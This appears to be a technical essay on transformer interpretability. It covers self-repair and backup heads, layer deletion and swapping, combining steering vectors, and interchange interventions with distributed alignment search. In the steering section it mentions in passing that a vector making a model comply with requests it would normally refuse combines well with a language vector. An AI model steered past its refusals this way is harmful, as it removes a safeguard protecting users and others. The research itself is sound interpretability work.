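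Six of the eight heads in that layer write in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they remove about 91% of its output. To check that the six heads were reacting to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from their value inputs. The fraction of L0H2's output left in the residual stream then stayed at 0.91, so most of the deletion depends on the heads reading that output.

Attribution is misleading when a later component deletes what an earlier one wrote. Suppose a model is completing "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", and we measure the logit of "bottom" minus the logit of "top". An early head, W, adds 3 to this difference on every text, as a by-product of something that only the early layers use. A later head, E, reads W's output and adds −0.9 times that amount, or −2.7. A third head, A, responds to "either on the top" and adds 1. The final difference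 is 3 − 2.7 + 1 = 1.3.

| Head | Contribution by attribution | Fall in the difference when removed |
|---|---|---|
| W, the early writer | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| E, the eraser | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| A, which uses the prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Attribution gives W the most credit for the answer "bottom" and A a third as much, although A is the only head that used the prompt. Removing W lowers the difference only to 1.0, because E then has nothing to cancel. E appears to promote "top", although it only cancels W's output.

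Janiak and colleagues wrote the cupboard prompt and three similar ones for the real model. L0H2 had a large attributed contribution on each. When they fed L0H2 unrelated text instead, its measured contribution did not change, so it cannot have been using the prompt. Four other heads with high attribution lost most of it when given unrelated text. Janiak and colleagues note that all this concerns one head in one small model.

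Evidence from newer models is broader, though it concerns whole layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, what each layer adds tends to point partly against what the layer just before it added, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart don't show this pattern. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear at 21%.

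They also changed the size of one layer's write in Llama 3.1 8B. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and shrinking it weakened the opposition. The opposition changed almost linearly with the size of the write. To find which directions the next layer opposes, they approximated that layer by a matrix and measured its response to a small push along each of fifty main directions in the earlier write. Many directions had a response near −1, meaning that the next layer removes almost all of the push. Others had a response near 0.5, so the push grows by about half. The fifty directions hold only a little over 15% of each write's variance, so these results describe only part of the write.

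Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this. The pattern is missing in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. This is a problem because much of what researchers know about individual components comes from GPT-2 small.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The name-completion task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". It gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56. Three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers, called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

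Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all three name mover heads with their average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the identity of the names. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy the name. They called the eight most influential of these backup name movers. Four closely resembled the originals. The other four included two that copied both names equally and one that seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

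Part of the recovery comes from a different mechanism than the backup heads. Two heads in GPT-2 small normally lower the logit of the name that the name movers copy, and they lower it less when the name movers raise it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to these two heads.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would favor models with backup components. But the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, and it still compensated when a layer was disrupted. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Typically, one later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, while the remaining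 attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads, a less drastic change than removing a whole layer, and used ordinary text from the models' training distribution instead of a narrow task. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Heads in the later layers of every model they tested showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from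 one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this needs no other component to react, because removing a head usually shortens the stream and the final normalisation then divides by less. If $S$ is the scale before removal, $S'$ the scale after it and $c$ the head's contribution, and if nothing else changes and the replacement contributes nothing, the logit changes by

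$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,c$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it makes the stream 2% shorter, then $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, not −0.5, so the 2% change in length hides nearly two fifths of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is removed, normalisation makes up for around 30% of its direct contribution on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap the share on each token between 0% and 100% to get a usable average. Much of the remaining compensation comes from a few MLP neurons that were erasing the head's output and stop when it disappears, as E does when W is removed. In Llama-7B, one neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. Which neurons compensate depends on the prompt. For one head in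 Pythia-160m, each neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the compensation on at most 16% of the tokens.

### Redundancy or dependence

Engineers build redundancy on purpose. For example, a website may run two servers so that if one fails, the other takes over without users noticing. This fits well with encapsulation, because both servers are behind the same interface and neither depends on how the other works.

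Like the second server, backup heads keep the output almost unchanged when another head is removed, but Rushing and Nanda report that they also copy names on other kinds of text when nothing has been removed. Normalisation amplifies whatever remains in the stream, right or wrong, so it is not a safety mechanism in any useful sense.

Backup heads write different things depending on whether the name movers have acted. In software, if deleting one function changes what another returns, the two are coupled, even if the program still prints the right answer. Someone who studied a backup head only in the intact model would therefore describe its role wrongly. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their 26-head explanation of the task by removing the same heads from the explanation and from the full model. When they removed randomly chosen heads, the two had similar logit differences.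 When they removed sets of heads picked to expose gaps, the logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

Rushing and Nanda offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call speculative. Perhaps an early component writes to the stream that a name needs copying, the first suitable head copies it, and that head's output signals that the copying is done. A backup head would then need to read only this signal, which would be a real interface. They found some support for this idea: backup heads copied names when given the stream that the name movers normally read, and certain heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input beforehand.

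However, Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction heads and the heads that record the previous token don't seem to be repaired in this way. Nobody in these studies isolated the signal that the backup heads respond to, and McGrath and colleagues list it among their open questions. Until someone finds a direction in the stream that switches these heads on and off, the evidence that components affect each other is stronger than the evidence that they do so through a specific signal in the stream.

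### Skipping and swapping whole layers

Despite this dependence between components, removing a whole layer usually isn't disastrous. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. However, deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one.

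In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) experimented on Llama 2, a Meta model whose smallest version has 32 layers. They skipped many middle layers at once, ran them in reverse or random order, or gave them all the same input and averaged the results. Performance declined gradually in each case, with mathematical and reasoning tasks suffering most. Random order did less damage than skipping the layers, so layers still contribute something useful when their input comes from a different layer than usual. They compare the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding some strokes or none.

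Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one was the most harmful change tested, far worse than skipping them, and performance soon fell to chance. The middle layers therefore seem to read and write the same representation but do different things with it.

A common format like this doesn't restrict access the way encapsulation does, though the two are easily confused. Several programs might edit the same text file using the same conventions for headings and dates. Many of them could run in a different order with a similar result, but each could still change any line that another had written. Swapping layers tests whether the stream means roughly the same thing at different depths, which is part of stability. It doesn't test whether access is restricted, and a common format may even make unintended reading easier, because if one layer can interpret a write, all of them can.

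The robustness could also arise because removing a layer that adds only a little to a long running sum has little effect, whatever format the layer writes in. The high similarity that Sun and colleagues measured between the streams at different middle layers is therefore weak evidence of a shared format, since a slowly changing sum would produce it too. The experiments in which models performed better with layers reordered than with layers skipped are stronger evidence.

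*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) again found that shuffling the early layers or the last two was very harmful, and interpreted the other layers' tolerance of shuffling as a sign that several layers work at the same level of abstraction. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) repeated a block of four middle layers without any training and measured gains on some simple reasoning tasks. These gains are consistent with the failure of the copied centre layer, because here the other layers stayed in place. Models trained to reuse the same layers in a loop tolerated layer swaps less well than ordinary models.

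*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, distinguishes replacing one layer with a copy of another from exchanging the two, so that both still run. In GPT-2 medium, replacement barely changed the predictions for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, with a KL divergence from the original below 0.1. In Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, the average KL divergence for neighbouring pairs was 1.13, even after leaving out three pairs for which the measure broke down. In all the models Garcia tested, exchange changed the predictions no more than replacement did. In Pythia, the gap grew during training.

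Garcia also used the tests to choose which layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, choosing by the exchange test was several times safer than choosing by the replacement test, but in Llama-3.1-8B the two were equally safe. Even with the better test, deleting three layers of Qwen3-8B raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 10.2%, compared with 2.5% for deleting one. How interchangeable the layers are depends a good deal on the model, and the older results from GPT-2 probably make layers look more interchangeable than they are.

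### Adding several directions at once

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Researchers usually get the vector by averaging the activations on texts that show some trait, such as conciseness, and subtracting the average on texts that don't. If traits had separate channels, researchers could add two vectors and get both traits at full strength.

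Adding vectors is simple, but independently extracted vectors overlap. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone at one layer, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. If each vector has length 1, adding the first pair gives a push of only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each trait's direction, while adding the second pair gives 1.46. The push also depends on the vectors' lengths. If the concise vector had length 3 and the expert vector length 1, the push along the expert direction would be 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35, steering the model away from sounding expert. *ORBIT* finds that lengths differ considerably between traits and that the trait with the longest vector changes from layer to layer.

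Perpendicular vectors avoid this. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that adding vectors works reliably when they are nearly perpendicular and each is applied at a suitable layer and strength. A vector for the output language combined well with one that makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Combining the language vector with one for conciseness was less reliable at later layers, where the two overlap more.

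Vectors added to the residual stream can interact in later layers even if they are perpendicular. Suppose a neuron reads along (1, 1) with a bias of −1.5, so it activates only when the reading exceeds 1.5. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone gives a reading of 1, which leaves the neuron inactive, but adding both gives 2, which activates it. Adding a long vector also shrinks every other reading, because normalisation scales down the whole stream.

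*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) measured the side effects of applying two steering vectors together in two models. Every method tested reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15%. One trait often dominated, and many outputs were somewhat incoherent. Adding both vectors at the same layer, scaled to equal length, gave the most coherent text, and the paper suggests that vectors at different layers may amplify each other. However, *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites earlier findings that adding several vectors at one layer can be destructive and that separate layers work better. Its own method keeps the vectors fixed and trains gates to control them, so it is less simple than plain addition. The disagreement may come from differences in the traits, models or steering strengths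 the studies used.

The correction between neighbouring layers could also explain why effective steering doses are sometimes as high as ten times a feature's highest natural value. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer's ability to cancel a write begins to weaken once the write is more than doubled. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a steering vector has to be large enough to overwhelm this correction. They also suggest that steering along directions the next layer does not correct might need smaller doses, but they have not tried it.

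## Swapping the contents of a learned subspace

Steering adds a vector that a researcher has prepared, and the resulting stream may be unlike any that arises on ordinary text. A more controlled experiment runs the model on two inputs and replaces part of its internal state in one run with the corresponding part from the other. If that part lies in a small subspace and the model then behaves as if one fact about the input had changed, this is the most direct evidence available that the model passes the fact through that subspace.

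### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, needs a base input and a source input. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a given layer. The researcher then reruns the model on the base input and overwrites part of the activation there with the source's. Resample ablation does this to a component's whole output. To overwrite only a subspace, let $V$ be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it. The new activation is

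$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + VV^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

$V^\top$ measures how far the two activations differ along each direction, and $V$ turns those measurements back into a vector. The resulting $h'$ matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. Later components run on $h'$ as usual.

A tiny network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows the arithmetic. It takes two inputs $p$ and $q$, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to report whether both are true. Its hidden units are

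$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8. The obvious algorithm for this task stores $p$, stores $q$ and then combines them. If the network works that way, something in the hidden layer should hold $p$, and swapping it should have the same effect as changing $p$ alone. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. With the source's $p$, the base becomes (1, 1), so the answer after the swap should be "true".

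| Activation | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Base with the source's $h_1$ | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
| Base after a swap along (0.94, 0.34) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

The direction (0.94, 0.34) encodes $p$, although neither hidden unit does on its own. The base's dot product with this direction is 0 and the source's is 1, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base and doesn't change the information about $q$.

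### Learning the subspace

In a real model, nobody knows the direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, finds it by gradient descent. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. DAS then learns a rotation of the layer's activation so that some coordinates stand for one variable, some for another, and the rest for everything else.

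At each training step, DAS swaps one variable's coordinates between a base and a source, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with what the proposed algorithm gives after the same swap. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights. The columns of $V$ are the directions that the rotation assigns to the variable. The original method chose the number of dimensions by trial and error, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this with a mask learned along with the rotation.

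The method's score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The small network has 16 pairs of base and source. Swapping along (0.94, 0.34) gives the right answer on all of them, so the score is 100%. Swapping $h_1$ gives the right answer on 15, all but the pair in the table. But making no swap gives the right answer on 12, because changing $p$ often doesn't affect whether both inputs are true. A score therefore means little without this baseline. On tasks with few possible answers, the wrong subspace can score nearly as well as the right one.

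Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a network trained to answer "true" when two pairs of objects both match or neither does, and "false" when only one matches. For example, (A, A, B, B) is true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables: whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair does. With the best settings, DAS found subspaces for both variables in the first layer and scored 1.00, while an exhaustive search over groups of neurons scored 0.60. By the third layer, DAS scored about 0.50, which is chance. The high scores are the best of three attempts, on the same data that trained the rotation.

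Two subspaces can both get a perfect score and still hold different kinds of information. Geiger and colleagues searched inside the subspace for "the left pair matches" and found no part that held the identity of the first object, so the network had apparently stored the relation itself. They then applied DAS to BERT, a language model from 2018, which had been further trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace for whether one word implies the other, again with a perfect score, but it split almost perfectly into a part for each word. The model had stored the two words there, and later layers could work out the relation. A programmer would want to know whether an interface supplies the relation or the words needed to compute it, and the swap score alone doesn't show which.

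They also ran the search on networks with random weights, which perform at chance. The search could not raise the score in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because the search then had so many random directions to exploit. Transformers have wide layers too, which matters for the objections below.

### Narrow channels between attention heads

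Another approach is to look for a subspace in the weights and use swaps only to check it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) did this in *Talking Heads* for the heads behind GPT-2 small's name completion. They started from the composition score, which they found too noisy for whole heads in a model of this size. They then multiplied each head's value map by its write map and used a standard factorisation to split the resulting matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. When they scored the pieces separately, individual pieces stood out.

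Wang and colleagues had already worked out which heads exchange information in this task. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from the repeated name. In one of them, L8H6, one piece matches the queries of the name mover L9H9 at five standard deviations above the head's average. L3H0, a head that detects repeated tokens, feeds the values of the inhibition heads mainly through two of its pieces. Merullo and colleagues therefore found a one-dimensional channel into queries and a two-dimensional one into values.

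They found no such channel into keys. In their example, which paired a head that records the previous token (L4H11) with an induction head (L5H5), no piece stood out. Induction is the standard example of two heads communicating through the stream, so either this pair uses many directions or the method misses the ones it uses.

The inhibition score is L9H9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the repeated name. Deleting the best-matching piece from one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7% to 14%, though deleting it from L7H3 had little effect. The score fell from 0.7 to about 0.3 when each inhibition head kept only its best-matching piece, and to 0.04 when each kept only its strongest piece. The channel is therefore not the strongest thing these heads write, which is one reason scoring whole heads can miss it.

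They then replaced an inhibition head's output with multiples of its channel direction, regardless of the sentence. At one end of the range, L9H9 avoided the first name, and at the other end it avoided the second. So the direction encodes a position in the sentence, and the same signal works for any pair of names. Swapping the channel's contents between sentences that differ only in the order of the names removed 97.5% of the correct name's logit lead on average and changed the prediction in 35% of cases.

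*Talking Heads* extends this to lists. Each prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model should continue with the missing one. One direction from each of three inhibition heads gives a three-dimensional subspace. Merullo and colleagues set the heads' outputs to points on a grid in that subspace and recorded which object L9H9 attended to. The subspace divided into regions, one for each position in the list. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and broke up.

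They think this crowding helps to explain why the model does badly on longer lists. Setting the three heads to the region for the right object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The researchers chose the region using the right answer's place in the list, so the gains show what L9H9 can read from the subspace but are little evidence of whether the inhibition heads could ever write there so accurately.

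Four other heads, L6H1, L6H2, L6H7 and L8H3, may also communicate with L9H9, since each has a piece that strongly matches L9H9's queries. L8H3 does not act as an inhibition head. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it points L9H9 to plausible continuations of the text, but the experimental support is mixed. If several kinds of head influence what one head attends to, the inhibition channel is only one of its inputs, much like one argument of a function.

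### Variables and tasks

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer to find the value of a variable in small programs made of lines such as `b = a`. The model had to follow a chain of assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. They conclude from interchange interventions that it learns to use the residual stream as addressable memory, with specialised heads carrying values from one token position to another.

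This is closer to a programmer's notion of storage than a single shared vector is. But some of the addressing comes from the architecture, which gives each token its own stream, and doesn't require separate subspaces within one stream. The model also learned only this task, so it may have had more room to keep values apart than a general language model has.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied a general model, Llama-3-8B. Each prompt contained 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. They also made a corrupted version of each prompt that kept the format and length but broke the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. They used 34 relations with 90 queries each.

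They found the subspace without DAS, by measuring how the stream at the query varies together with the target outputs across prompts and keeping the directions that account for 98% of that shared variation. At layer 30, this gave a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of the stream's 4,096. They then ran the corrupted prompt and inserted parts of the stream from the intact prompt.

| What they took from the intact prompt | Accuracy |
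|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |
| The whole stream at the query | 65.5% |

The model scores 66.0% on the intact prompts, so the subspace restores 78.8% of what the corruption removed, and the rest of the stream restores none of it. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues inserted contents from a prompt with a different relation, and the answer followed the new relation in 58.8% of cases. With random subspaces of the same size, the rate was 2.3%, close to the 2.5% without any intervention. They saw the same general pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and in a word-translation task, but they say this does not make the whole mechanism low-dimensional.

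The design makes it hard to tell what the subspace holds. Swaps at layer 30, the second-last of the model's 32 layers, use the same query on both sides, and by then the intact run may already have computed the answer. The swap could be transferring "Paris" rather than "give the capital", and choosing the directions by their relation to the target outputs makes this more likely. A stricter test would take the contents from a prompt about a different country. If the model then gave the capital of the base country, the subspace would hold the relation.

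The size of the subspace also depends on the method. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a statistical test to select 1,180 dimensions in Llama-3.1 70B. Patching larger subspaces restored more of the performance on corrupted prompts, and at every size the selected subspace did better than random ones. The information seems to be spread across many directions in gradually decreasing amounts, rather than confined to a narrow channel with a definite edge.

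### A swap through a direction the model never uses

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping the contents of a subspace can change a model's output exactly as intended even when that subspace plays no part in the model's normal computation.

Suppose a component has a two-dimensional activation. The first number is 1 when the correct name comes first in the sentence and −1 when it comes second, but no later component reads it. A later component reads the second number and would change its output if that number became 1. The second number is 0 on every real input, so the component contributes nothing, and the model gets the name's position from elsewhere in the model. Let the activation be (−1, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the source input.

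| Direction of the swap | New activation | What the later component reads |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), which varies but has no effect | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1), which has an effect but never varies | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them | (0, 1) | 1 |

Along the diagonal, the source and base differ by 0.71 × 2 = 1.41. The swap multiplies the diagonal direction by 1.41 and adds the result, (1, 1), to the base. A difference in the number that nothing reads has therefore changed the number that otherwise never varies. A search such as DAS that rewards only the right change in output would pick the diagonal, although the model never uses it.

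An MLP layer's hidden neurons leave a lot of room for misleading directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 stream dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues argue that when one component passes a feature to another through the stream, every MLP layer between them is likely to contain a misleading direction for that feature. These layers receive the feature whether or not they use it, so some of the directions that have no effect will still vary with it.

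They tested this on name completion by swapping the order of the names. They examined the layer 8 MLP and the residual stream after that layer. Layer 8 sits between the inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from its MLP. Both experiments used DAS to learn a single direction and tested it on sentences with new names, objects and templates. In the table, a fall of 100% means that the correct name's average lead is zero.

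| What they swapped | Fall in the right name's lead | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

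In the MLP layer, swapping the contents of one direction removed nearly half the lead, while swapping all the neurons slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's write map ignores eliminated most of the direction's effect. Even with the layer's weights replaced by random numbers, there was a direction with a stronger effect, so the effect can't be evidence of anything the layer learned.

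Several checks supported the direction found in the stream. Removing the part that the name movers ignore made little difference, the inhibition heads write along the direction, and its cosine with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend running such searches in the stream because everything a position passes on must go through it, so information from earlier components can't bypass the swap, as it can when the swap is inside an MLP layer. But swapping along this one direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole stream, which suggests that DAS, which is optimized to change the output, somewhat overstates what normally passes through the direction.

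The problem also affects knowledge editing. Makelov and colleagues found that swapping the value along a single direction in an MLP layer could make GPT-2 XL give the wrong city for a landmark, but the effect vanished when they removed the ineffective part of the direction. They showed that such swaps are nearly equivalent to small edits of the layer's write map. This may explain why the editing method ROME can change a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

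### The reply

Several developers of DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and call these cases discoveries about how the network represents things.

Part of the reply concerns a three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues used as an illustration. For an input $x$, its hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so only the third passes $x$ to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping the component along the diagonal of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5.

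Wu and colleagues apply the test for ineffective parts to the third unit, which both sides regard as genuine. The unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using that vector in the swap formula gives an output of 1.8, so the test seems to reject a genuine direction.

But the formula needs directions of length 1, and this one has length 0.45. After rescaling, the swap gives 5 and the third unit passes. According to the reply, rescaling makes its case stronger, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. The misleading diagonal also passes, because removing its ineffective part leaves a vector along the same line. So the test can't distinguish the two in this network, though not for the reason given in the reply. This doesn't affect the GPT-2 results, where the test gave very different answers for the MLP layer and the stream.

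The reply's broader argument is better. The activations a network produces on real inputs usually won't be perpendicular to directions that later components ignore. A genuine representation will therefore often have a part with no effect, so having one is no sign of an illusion. Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The learned MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions, compared with about 85% in their own study of the model Alpaca, so they would call the GPT-2 result a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the prediction by itself.

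Wu and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues that the MLP case will be common, and that the examples show that researchers need to think carefully about the geometry. Makelov and colleagues, in turn, admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true explanation, and that in their three-unit network a rotation of the hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They also can't rule out that the MLP layer contains two real signals that normally cancel, though they consider this unlikely because the same would have to be true in layer after layer.

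In deciding whether a direction is an interface, it matters more whether the direction carries information when the model runs normally than whether the effect of swapping it is called an "illusion". The MLP direction looks much like an optional function argument that no caller ever sets. A debugger could change the function's result by setting the argument, but no part of the program passes information that way. A researcher who claims to have found an interface should at least check that the swap still works after removing whatever the reading component ignores, and that the writing component's output normally varies along what remains.

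### Maps that can be any function

DAS allows only rotations, so each variable has to occupy a flat subspace. Geiger and colleagues note that their definitions would also work with invertible, trainable non-linear maps, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the method in terms of a general invertible function. But Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that without any limit on the map, almost every network can be aligned with almost every algorithm.

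The small network for "both are true" shows why. Suppose its hidden layer maps the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) to four arbitrary points, A, B, C and D, from which the later layers produce the right answers. A sufficiently flexible function can translate A into (0, 0), B into (0, 1), and so on. Swapping $p$ between B and D then turns B into D, and the network gives its usual answer for D. All 16 swaps succeed as long as the four points differ. The score is perfect, but the function organised the information, so the experiment doesn't show how the network computes its answer.

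A flexible map can also send a swapped combination to an activation that never occurs on real inputs but happens to produce the wanted output. Sutter and colleagues report that such maps reached 100% on name completion even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A perfect score does mean, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes it, that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm, but when the map is unrestricted, this agreement may come from the map.

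Insisting on flat subspaces makes sense in the residual stream because a read map can pick them out. The stream may also contain information that only a complicated function can decode, but no single head could use it directly. Restricting the map to flat subspaces therefore helps make the result relevant to interfaces. The restriction doesn't remove the risk entirely, since the search on very wide random networks used only rotations.

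### What a successful swap leaves untested

Of the four tests for an interface, a swap most directly tests sufficiency, which the better studies partly establish. The strongest evidence for sufficiency is that transferring the other 4,023 dimensions in Llama-3-8B restored nothing, whereas a second route through the same stream should have shown up in that test. In GPT-2 small, the inhibition channel accounts for nearly all of the average lead but only 35% of the predictions, so either part of the signal travels elsewhere or the channel is slightly too weak to decide many cases.

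A swap can't show whether only some components have access to the subspace. It overwrites the subspace after every earlier component has written and before any later one has read, so the result is the same whether one head or a hundred use it. Finding out which components write there requires a weight analysis like that of Merullo and colleagues, or a record of what each component adds along the learned direction.

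Most swaps test non-interference only weakly, because the base and source usually share a template and differ in one respect, so the other information in the stream hardly changes. The long lists in *Talking Heads* are a more demanding test. The problem there arose inside the channel, where too many list positions had to share three dimensions.

There is some evidence that these subspaces are stable across inputs. Makelov and colleagues tested their direction on new sentences, and Merullo and colleagues found the inhibition heads active in two tasks and, on ordinary web text, mainly where a list continues. Evidence for stability across depth is thinner, because each of these studies fixed its subspace at one layer or between particular heads. The subspace in Llama-3-8B also doesn't carry over to unrelated tasks. When Tang and colleagues used a subspace of equal size estimated from unrelated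 relations, the model switched to the injected relation in only 3.3% of cases. Those 70 or so dimensions may reliably encode one family of relations, but the model doesn't use them to represent every task it infers.

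## Dividing the whole residual stream into subspaces

A swap experiment tests one subspace, for one fact that the researchers chose in advance. Even if it succeeds, the rest of the stream may not be modular, just as a program can have one well-isolated function while everything else in it shares global variables. To find out, researchers have tried to divide the whole stream into subspaces at once. In a modular stream, these subspaces should vary independently, and the model should use the same one whenever it needs the same kind of information.

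### Features that exclude each other

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for such a division. Unlike distributed alignment search, their method doesn't require proposing an algorithm first. The idea comes from superposition, in which features that are rarely or never active together, such as "the previous token is 'the'" and "the previous token is 'Mary'", can share dimensions with little interference. Features that often occur together, such as the previous token and the topic of the text, would interfere if they overlapped, so training should push them towards perpendicular directions. Each group of mutually exclusive features would then get its own subspace, which would work like a variable that takes one value at a time.

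They checked this in the toy network that compresses features into a narrow vector and reconstructs them, using 40 features in two groups of 20 and a vector of 12 numbers. Each group had exactly one active feature on 75% of inputs and none on the rest. After training, features overlapped within a group but were perpendicular to those in the other group, and each group occupied five dimensions. The separation weakened when each group had no active feature on 75% of inputs, since the two groups were then seldom active together. It also required enough dimensions, and with four groups in 10 dimensions, the two largest groups overlapped.

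### Minimising the distance to a neighbour

Researchers can observe a real model's activations but not its feature groups. Suppose a stream has three dimensions, with one group of three features in the xy plane and another group along the z axis. At most one feature per group is active at a time, so the activations fall on three lines when projected onto the xy plane. They spread over an area when projected onto the xz plane, because that plane mixes the two groups. Points on a line have much closer neighbours than points spread over an area. For 10,000 random points, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.00005 on a line of length 1 and about 0.005 in a square of side 1.

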